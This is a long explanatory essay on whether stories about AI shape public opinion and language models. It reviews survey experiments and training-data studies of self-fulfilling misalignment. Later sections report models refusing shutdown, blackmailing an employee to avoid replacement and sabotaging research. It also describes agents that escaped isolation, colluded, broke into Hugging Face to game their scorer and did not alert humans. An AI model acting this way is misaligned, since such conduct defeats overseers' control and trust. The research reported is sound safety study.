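Pictures of film machines also had no effect by themselves. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested them in the same March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults that Brewer and colleagues used to study viewing habits. Everyone read a short definition of AI, accompanied by text and pictures that were each assigned at random. The text was a sentence about AI's promise, a sentence about its dangers, both sentences or neither. One group saw no pictures, while the others saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly-looking household robots, or two menacing film machines (a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film).

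Participants then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4. Average support didn't differ significantly among the four picture groups. With 548 people in the film group and 461 in the group without pictures, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of about 0.16 points between them, but could easily have missed a difference of 0.08.

The pictures did have a small effect in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film machines with the sentence about dangers, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants with the sentence about promise. That gap overstates the effect, because it compares the two extremes of sixteen groups with only about 120 people in each. Chance alone would typically put about 0.3 of a point between the highest and lowest groups. Still, the combined effect was statistically significant, and it makes sense.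 Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what to conclude about AI from the pictures alone. Someone who sees a Terminator next to a neutral definition may take it as a joke, but a sentence about the end of humanity makes the picture's point clear.

### Stating the danger outright

People's opinions changed more when researchers told them what could go wrong. In Weisberg and colleagues' first study, half the paragraphs mentioned unintended mutations and the possibility of eugenics. People who read about these risks gave an average answer of 1.43, compared with 1.87 for the rest, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. In the second study everyone read about the risks, and the order of risks and benefits made no difference. Writers cite *Brave New World* to warn about eugenics, among other things, and here a warning about eugenics may have changed opinions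 without mentioning the title. But the two risks always appeared together, so the mention of mutations could account for the whole effect.

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards these people took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning that the data were that many times more likely if views had changed than if they had not. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is surprising because most such warnings centre on that fear.

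This part of the experiment compares the same people before and after reading, rather than comparing randomly chosen groups. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. The questions about safety testing also differed the second time, which could account for part of that change. The change in views of AI's effect on society was so clear that it is harder to explain away. It shows that an hour or less of reading can change some opinions about AI, which makes it more informative that anthropomorphic wording had no such effect.

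Reading a single sentence about AI has a smaller effect. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, average support was 2.59 among people who read a sentence about AI's promise, 2.41 among those who read one about its dangers, 2.55 among those who read both and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the difference between the promise and danger groups was significant, at a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. The sentence about dangers said that AI "could spell the end of humanity", but people who read it were not significantly less supportive than people who read neither sentence.

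A longer text doesn't seem to be enough to change opinions, although Bingaman and colleagues thought it might do more. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev gave students whole articles that presented AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box, or as both, and found no discernible effect on their opinions. The only effect was that the article with both views left students with stronger positive emotions. A better explanation may be that Weisberg and colleagues named particular risks, while the sentence about AI mentioned only "many dangers". Bingaman and colleagues cite research on nanotechnology that suggests people respond more to specific risks to individuals than to broad ones. Films usually show a specific danger to someone the audience cares about, so these results from vague sentences may understate the effect of films.

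### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics of the existential risk movement argue that talk of human extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, stories like *The Terminator* could do damage even among people who don't believe them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the critics' claim on 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

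Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to see five news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none. Each headline came with a short introductory text. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

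The table gives the difference between people who saw the headlines about catastrophe and people who saw none. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
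| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. That result, a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, just missed significance after the correction, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it, which is a better reason to doubt it than the narrow miss. The June result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

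In the February experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms. Alarm about one kind of risk may increase alarm about others rather than reduce it. In the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had seen. Those ratings date from 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and people might rate the catastrophic risks higher now.

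Ratings are a fairly weak test of distraction, because a participant can give every risk ten out of ten. A parliament with time for one bill on AI, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. Asking people to divide an imaginary hundred million dollars between the two kinds of risk would be a stronger test. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

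Even a harder test on the public would not cover the institutions that critics often worry about most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction of individuals, but says they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. Experiments in which a few thousand people read headlines can't settle that argument. Settling it would take a study, probably not randomised, of budgets, hiring and legislative time.

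### Whole films and short stories

Stories can make a strange technology easier to understand, which is one reason a film might sometimes raise acceptance of it. Appel, Krause and colleagues tested this with 56 students in *Meaning Through Fiction*. They randomly assigned 29 students to watch *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of about the same length and popularity in which journalists interview a man who says he is building a time machine. Both groups answered questions about robots that care for old people after the film and again about two weeks later.

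Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what such robots could do than the other group, by one point on a five-point scale and by 0.97 two weeks later. This isn't very surprising, since the film shows a robot helping an old man. Their willingness to use such robots was only 0.16 of a point higher than the other group's, and 0.12 higher after two weeks, and neither difference was statistically significant. With so few students, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 of a point or more, so it can't rule out a useful increase in acceptance, or a decrease.

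Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance, because they found an indirect effect in three steps:

1. The film made the idea of a care robot clearer by 1.00 point.
2. For each extra point of clarity, students felt that such robots fitted their own lives and principles better by 0.38 of a point.
3. For each extra point of fit, they were more willing to use the robots by 0.79 of a point.

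Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.30 of a point. But only the first step relies on random assignment. The other two compare students who happened to differ in clarity and fit, so they have the same weakness as a survey. The questions in the last step also overlap, because someone who says that care robots agree with her principles is already close to saying that she would use one. If this route does add 0.30, something else about the film may have lowered acceptance, since the total effect is only 0.16. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off.

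In a field experiment by Mara and Appel, *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), 75 people met Telenoid, a real humanlike robot, after reading a short story about it, a factual leaflet or nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), a site about the psychology of fiction, those who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than the others did. The comparison with the leaflet group suggests that the story had an effect that information alone didn't. A reader who has already met the robot as a character has some idea of what it is for and how to behave towards it.

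This explanation doesn't apply to every story. *Robot and Frank* is a friendly film, and Appel and colleagues say that stories that present a technology as the dangerous result of human arrogance might have the opposite effect. An audience could come away from *The Terminator* with an equally clear idea of robots and reject them. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch a friendly film, a frightening film or one without robots, with far more than 29 people in each group.

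People also discount what they see in fiction to some extent. In an experiment for her University of Sheffield thesis, Naneva presented the same robots as either real or fictional. Participants who thought the robots were real reported more positive attitudes, both to those robots and to robots in general, though a less direct measure showed no difference. According to Appel and colleagues, Rapp and others found that readers use what they pick up from a story to answer questions about the real world, but less so when the story is fantastic than when it is set in ordinary life. Audiences may therefore learn more about robots from a film about a care robot than from one with time travel.

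A story can also change an opinion that researchers didn't expect it to change. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories lowered trust in politics or made people feel powerless, as is often assumed. If they had measured only trust and powerlessness, they would have reported no effect. Most of the experiments on AI measured support for it or fear of it, so they could have missed a change in, for example, what people think citizens are justified in doing to stop it.

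### One exposure and a lifetime of viewing

All these experiments measure the effect of one more exposure on people who have already had many. An American adult who saw a picture of a Terminator in March 2020 had probably known about the character for years, and so had most people in the group without pictures. If *The Terminator* shaped people's ideas about AI long ago, it did so in both groups, so comparing the groups can't reveal that influence. The experiment tested the effect of a reminder, and finding none is very weak evidence about the effect of the film itself.

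Small effects could also add up. If each film about dangerous AI made a viewer warier by 0.02 of a standard deviation, and the change lasted, fifty films would make that viewer warier by a full standard deviation, which is a very large effect. But to detect the effect of a single film reliably, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. That is several times as many as took part in all three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments together, and every experiment described here would have missed an effect that small.

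That is only a supposition. People may find each new killer robot less frightening than the last, and eventually boring. Friendly robots could also cancel out hostile ones. If the effects of frightening films added up, the people who watch the most science fiction should be clearly more afraid of AI, but surveys haven't consistently found that. People who are already enthusiastic about AI may watch more science fiction, which would hide some of the effect, but this would have to hide a very large effect to explain the survey results.

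Short experiments can also exaggerate effects, because researchers usually ask their questions a few minutes after the headline or article, before participants have had time to forget it or hear the other side. Appel and colleagues, unusually, tested people again two weeks later and found that they had a clearer idea of robots, which suggests that some effects of a film last at least that long. Hoes and Gilardi collected their results in a single sitting, so they don't show whether the extra worry about catastrophe lasted until the next day.

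An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI trust and AI fears* reports that watching films about AI polarised people, whether the film was hopeful or dark. Optimists became more willing to hand everyday tasks to AI, and sceptics became more guarded. If equal numbers of people move equally far in each direction, the average stays the same and the film appears to have had no effect.

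Polarisation would make the answers more spread out. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation was 0.93 among people who read neither sentence and between 0.86 and 0.93 in the other three text groups. If the sentences had pushed optimists up and sceptics down by even 0.2 of a point each, it would have risen to roughly 1.1, so the sentences don't seem to have polarised readers. A full-length film might, and researchers who show one should report the spread of the answers as well as the average.

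An experiment could directly test the effect of years of viewing, but it would be expensive. Researchers could recruit teenagers who have seen few films about AI, randomly assign them to watch either one such film a month or one of similar quality on another subject, and question them for several years. They couldn't stop the comparison group from hearing about films like The Terminator at school, so they would still underestimate the films' influence.

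## What happens when AI models are trained on stories about AI

Most adults have heard of the Terminator, so researchers can't easily compare them with people who haven't. With a language model, researchers can control what the training text says about AI. Some have used this to look for *self-fulfilling misalignment*, in which a model behaves badly because its training text describes AI systems that behave badly.

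### How text about AI could shape a model

Developers build an AI assistant in stages, and text about AI could matter at each of them.

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. To predict how a story about a ship's computer continues, it has to pick up what ships' computers do in stories.
2. In post-training, developers train the model on sample conversations in which an assistant answers well, and reward the answers they prefer.
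3. In use, the model receives an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant" and continues as such an assistant would. If post-training never covered the situation, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) calls this fallback the "alignment prior", the range of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on, before any post-training, when it has to play a particular character. A model can draw on this range without having feelings or a wish to survive. The training text doesn't have to be fiction, since a research paper on how an AI might deceive its developers also describes a deceptive AI.

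*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes an early example that does involve fiction. A model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) refused to consent to being shut down, and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers estimated which training texts had most increased the likelihood of that reply. One was a passage from a sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which HAL tells the crew how much it enjoys working with human beings while one of them keeps his hand near the cutoff switch. This is suggestive, but the match may be partly in the wording, since both texts are about what a machine enjoys. The estimate also doesn't show whether the model would have consented if it had been trained without the novel.

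### Four models that differed in what they read about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. The first model got the ordinary text. For the second, the researchers replaced most of the text about AI with more of the other text. The last two got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of added documents about an AI in a difficult situation. In one model's documents, the AI takes the aligned action, meaning the one its developers would want, and in the other's it takes the misaligned action. Other AI models wrote the nearly 15 million added documents as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and summaries of film plots.

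Each of the test's 4,174 scenarios had two possible actions. In one scenario, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect spreads to new situations.

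The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last two columns, the models had gone through the same post-training and were instructed to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Training text | Matched, before post-training | Held-out, before | Matched, after | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
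| Misaligned examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misaligned examples at the end only | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Aligned examples at the end only | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Text about AI clearly can change how a model answers such questions. Among the four main models, the aligned examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The extra models with examples "at the end only" got the examples in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. They saw about a tenth as many added tokens, but before post-training their answers changed more.

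The case against existing text about AI is weaker. The ordinary model scored 45 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from a model with no preference. It also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever answer came first. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so a model that always did this would score exactly 50 per cent. Some of the gap between 45 and 31 per cent may therefore come from this habit rather than from anything the model had learned about how AIs behave.

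The misaligned examples give mixed evidence too. When spread throughout training, they raised misaligned choices by six points on the matched scenarios and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text, 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, making it easier for post-training to suppress. They didn't test this explanation. Oddly, the model's misaligned choices had already started to fall in the last tenth of pretraining, although it was still being trained on misaligned examples at the same rate. Each model cost about $35,000, so they trained only one for each kind of text, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

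Misaligned examples that came only at the end of training left the model worse than the baseline after post-training, but examples spread throughout training left it better. The second case is more like the real situation, because people have written about evil machines for a century and that writing is scattered through the web text that models learn from.

### How much does post-training change?

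The effect of the aligned examples lasted through training on about two million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and through further training on code and multiple-choice questions. But the aligned examples did not protect against *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts behaving badly in general. When Tice and colleagues trained their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports, all four became misaligned well beyond those subjects.

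Better post-training might have done as much as the added documents. Tice and colleagues ran the same test on OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two public models of about the same size, whose developers had not used these documents. Given the same instruction, the OLMo models made misaligned choices 8 and 13 per cent of the time on the matched scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for the model with aligned examples. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the OLMo models differ in other ways. Still, the post-training that Tice and colleagues used was fairly basic, and its safety examples dealt mostly with users who ask for something dangerous, not with an AI that might deceive its developers.

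*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a few later examples can undo the effect of training on many documents. In its invented task, a dispatcher chooses ships for a trading company, either by a charter of fair rules or by profit alone. A model was first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. After this training, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time when the two conflicted. When 164 of those examples instead showed a dispatcher putting profit first, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The model still described the charter accurately and said it preferred following rules to making a profit.

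The experiment doesn't measure the effect of stories, because no famous novel is about this charter. But it suggests that a model's earlier training data matters most on questions that later training leaves open. If that also holds for fiction, a developer could override the influence of decades of stories about murderous computers with a modest number of good examples, provided they covered the right situations.

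### What the filter took out

The difference between 45 and 31 per cent is the experiment's closest measure of the effect of existing stories, but the filter selected documents by the words in them, whether or not they were stories. It removed every document that named one of 32 fictional machines, such as HAL 9000 or Skynet, one of 29 AI safety organisations or one of nine AI companies. It also removed every document that used one of 151 general terms such as "large language model", or that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". The filter removed 9.3 per cent of the main training text, most often because of technical terms such as "machine learning".

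Among the removed documents was a news report on a public discussion of military AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Another was a podcast transcript in which the host advertises his networking course and his guest says that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species. Tice and colleagues chose such a broad filter to miss as little as possible. As a result, nobody can tell whether the improvement came from removing *The Terminator*, the safety research, the news or something unrelated to AI.

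The researchers tested fiction separately only by adding stories about good machines. In one set, they put a kind and steadfast AI companion into out-of-copyright novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. Another set had nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. Neither set reduced misaligned choices nearly as much as the aligned documents did. The stories were mostly plot and scenery, and their machines seldom faced the kind of decision used in the test. The aligned documents described the same situations as the matched scenarios, which may explain much of their success.

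### Anthropic's blackmail test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has blamed science fiction for blackmail by AI models. In a 2025 test with a fictional scenario, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in up to 96 per cent of trials, and models from other companies made similar threats. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the models no ethical way to achieve their goals, and that the company knew of no such case in real use at the time.

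In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail:

- The training meant to make Claude behave well had rewarded such behaviour by accident.
- Training in other skills had had a bad side effect.
- The safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They think the gap is mostly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools such as email. *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version, reports that when Anthropic repeated that training on a small scale with a smaller model, misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off. Kutasov and colleagues also report that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good answers, which they take as evidence against the other two explanations.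 This is reasonable evidence that the safety training didn't reward blackmail, but weaker evidence against a side effect of training in other skills, because the runs they describe used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness.

Their other evidence comes from a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. They think that under another name it keeps less of the character it learned in post-training and acts as it expects an AI in such a story to act. They write that these expectations "most likely" came from science fiction.

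The name test supports the idea of a fallback but doesn't show where the fallback comes from. Novels and films are also full of people who blackmail someone to save their jobs, and safety researchers have published many descriptions of AI systems that resist being shut down. The model may not have needed any example. A sample of its reasoning includes the points that being shut down would stop it from achieving its main goal and that it could use the affair to prevent the shutdown, both of which can be worked out from the scenario. Researchers could check this by replacing the AI in the scenario with a human employee about to be dismissed and seeing whether the model has the employee resort to blackmail just as often.

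Accounts outside the technical post dropped its cautious "most likely". Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the announcement on X, in which the company introduced its explanation with "We believe" and blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description covers news and essays as well as fiction, but the headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) mentions only science fiction. The company has published no experiment in which it removed science fiction from a model's training.

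### Teaching a model with better stories

Anthropic has published better evidence that stories can improve a model. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write openly fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the company's document on how Claude should behave. The stories were not about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them, about as much text as a hundred novels, significantly reduced misbehaviour in the fictional tests. With a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

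Kutasov and colleagues also tried about 12,000 stories in which the AI shows what they call good mental health, for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

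Anthropic's result seems to contradict that of Tice and colleagues, whose stories had little effect. Anthropic's models are more capable, and its stories describe the character's thoughts and the reasons for its decisions, which may make them easier to learn from than a story about a loyal companion on a raft. The tests also differ, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

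Training without stories also worked. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios much like the tests, using only responses in which the model behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also discussed the model's values, it fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well. Those conversations contain no fictional AI, so what helps seems to be good reasoning about hard choices, which stories are one way to provide. The success of training on good stories also doesn't prove that stories about AI caused the misbehaviour. Good stories could correct a habit that the model picked up from human blackmailers, or one that it worked out for itself.

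Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. This is only partly reassuring, because the company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on very similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that newer models from several companies still sabotaged code or helped with fraud in other simulations.

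### An experiment that would isolate fiction

To find out what fiction does, researchers would have to remove it and leave everything else in.

1. Sort the training text about AI into fiction (including reviews and plot summaries) and nonfiction, such as news and safety research.
2. Train one group of models on all of it, one without the fiction, one without the nonfiction and one without either. Replace what is missing with text of the same kind on other subjects, so that a model that loses *The Terminator* gets another thriller.
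3. Give every model the same post-training, including practice with tools.
4. Test the models on long tasks that don't resemble the plot of any well-known story.

Each group would need several models, to separate the effect of the text from chance. Five models in each of the four groups would cost about $700,000, at the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues paid. That is little money for a large AI company, but models of this size can't yet do long tasks with tools, and larger ones would cost far more. Sorting the text would also be difficult, because safety researchers mention Skynet and journalists illustrate their articles with it.

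A cheaper experiment could use the documents that Tice and colleagues have released. Researchers could sort the ones about misaligned AI by form, then add only the science fiction to the end of one model's pretraining and only the news articles and research papers to the end of another's. If the two models behaved alike, the effect would depend on what an AI does in a text, not on whether the text is fiction. The experiment would show whether novels deserve to be singled out, but not how much harm existing novels have done.

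### Should authors write differently?

If Kutasov and colleagues are right, people who write about murderous machines are unintentionally helping to make real ones behave badly, and stories about well-behaved AI would be an easy remedy. A group called Hyperstition has already collected hundreds of thousands of such stories, and Tice and colleagues used some of them. The problem could also grow. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, one of Kutasov's co-authors, worries about what will happen when models start to class themselves as superhuman AIs, because the text about such machines appears to be far more negative than the text about ordinary assistants.

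But one author can hardly make a difference. The misaligned documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment contained as much text as about 40,000 novels, yet spreading them throughout training left the model no worse after post-training. It makes more sense to ask developers to act than novelists, because developers choose the training text and can have a model write a hundred novels' worth of good examples. The objection that a model might read descriptions of dangerous AI also applies to safety researchers' findings and newspaper reports of accidents. People need those warnings, and some may need the novels too.

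Authors who want their stories to help align AI don't have to write about harmless machines. In many of the aligned documents, an AI considers a misaligned action and decides against it. Tice and colleagues think this is one reason adding those documents worked better than removing text about AI, which left the model with almost no examples of such decisions. A machine that could seize power and has reasons not to is also a better character for a novel than a loyal companion who is never tempted.

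## Which comparisons fit the behaviour of advanced AI

Some people mistake stories about AI for evidence of what will happen, while others wrongly dismiss a fear because a story made it famous.

The first mistake is to treat fiction as evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the term to a 2003 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most afraid of superintelligence. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people usually reply by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They don't believe these stories are true, but they argue as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen here. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to show that connecting brains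 to computers wouldn't make people much more powerful, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character didn't exist.

A forecaster can say "I don't know" or give several possibilities with a probability for each, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details, and each detail makes the whole story less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole plot has about an 11 per cent chance of being right. Yudkowsky thinks most of the work of forecasting is finding a reason to consider one possibility out of an enormous number. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that work. *AI 2027* explains its assumptions, which a screenwriter doesn't have to do, but Yudkowsky's warning applies to it too.

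Philosophers call the second mistake the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by where it came from. The philosopher Maarten Boudry comes close to it in *What Does AI Want?* by repeating Steven Pinker's complaint that "superintelligence" has a "comic-book prefix". The Social Science Research Council has published an analysis that fits AI doom scenarios into the stages of an apocalyptic prophecy, from a corrupt world through a warning and a time of trials to a final danger. A good flood forecast would fit most of those stages too, so the fit doesn't show that the scenarios are wrong. *WarGames* made Ronald Reagan worry about military computers, which did turn out to be vulnerable. If a film is someone's only reason for a fear, pointing this out removes the reason, but only evidence about AI can show whether the fear is justified.

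### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence so far comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each AI agent was instructed to use one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail, but the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be completed that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

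Three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and the reasoning the models write out before they act. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer, the program that marks the test, worked. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they looked for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. The technology newsletter Platformer said the investigation had corrected the newsletter's earlier account of the motive.

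The researchers had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Most agents gave more than one.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
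| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Hatred of people and a wish for freedom aren't on the list. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers had no time to check the labels closely. The model that did the labelling, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the researchers noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives a model. But the researchers read many passages themselves, and the agents' messages and actions support the same conclusion.

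A second case is much less well documented. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October as planned. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This suggests that the problem in July wasn't confined to one badly designed test. The report gives no information about what the model was trying to do when it exceeded its authorisation, so it can't be used to tell whether the model was acting more like a literal-minded machine or a rebellious one.

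### Creatures that turn on their makers

Frankenstein's creature takes revenge on the maker who abandoned him. Like Victor Frankenstein, AI developers make something they don't fully understand, but they don't abandon it, and they can retrain or delete it. The comparison fails as an explanation of causes. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, which a person might well resent, but the agents gave no grievance against OpenAI as a reason for the attack.

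Victor's failure to look after what he has made fits better. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. OpenAI might have foreseen the attack if it had watched them more closely. In WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, the director Guillermo del Toro says he wanted the Victor of his new film to share the arrogance of "tech bros". His film also adds a war profiteer who pays for the experiments. That makes it a better picture of the AI industry than Shelley's novel, since nobody builds a leading AI model alone.

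The comparison sensibly suggests that makers should remain responsible for a system after they launch it. It misleads when people conclude that a well-treated machine will be grateful. Tice and colleagues found that good examples in a model's training text can improve its choices, but imitation is enough to explain that without gratitude.

The robots of *R.U.R.* revolt mainly because people exploit them, and Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off. The July attack looked a little like a revolt in how it was organised. Agents that had never met divided up the work, recruited one another and wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective". Many recognised that the attack was against the rules. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered it.

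But the agents weren't fighting for their own survival. Some damaged or ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to give it up, but other agents persuaded it, and it concluded that the sacrifice was "rational". This is weaker evidence than a human sacrifice would be, because the model still exists after one agent's run ends, but it is still the opposite of what Skynet does. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, some of those quoted in the investigation decided to wait.

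Anthropic's blackmail test, in which models threatened an employee to avoid being shut down, seems to fit *The Terminator* better. The essayist chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*, doubts that it shows a survival instinct and argues that there are simpler explanations. A model may resist shutdown just to finish its job, as the models' reasoning in the test suggested. That could be dangerous even without hatred or a love of life.

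The agents' loyalty to each other is harder to explain. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in some cases, which may have taught them to treat an unfamiliar agent's request as an instruction. The investigation didn't cover training, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether this is right.

*The Terminator* supports two reasonable policies, keeping people in charge of weapons and making sure an off switch works. Its main distortion is that it leads people to watch for a machine that becomes conscious and hates them, and someone watching for that would have seen nothing wrong at OpenAI in July.

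### Machines that follow a goal too far

Of the machines in these films, HAL most resembles the July agents. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) also considers HAL a better warning than Skynet, and cites an early screenplay in which mission control blames HAL's breakdown on an "incompatible conflict" between its truth programming and its instructions to lie. This agrees with Clarke's explanation.

The July agents also faced a conflict, because they had to pass the test by a route that in many cases didn't exist. Unlike HAL, they could have stopped and reported that the task was impossible. According to Rojas, OpenAI found that some agents gave up on tasks they couldn't solve, while others that put in more reasoning effort tried increasingly risky approaches. The impossible tasks were also a mistake, whereas HAL's planners created its conflict on purpose.

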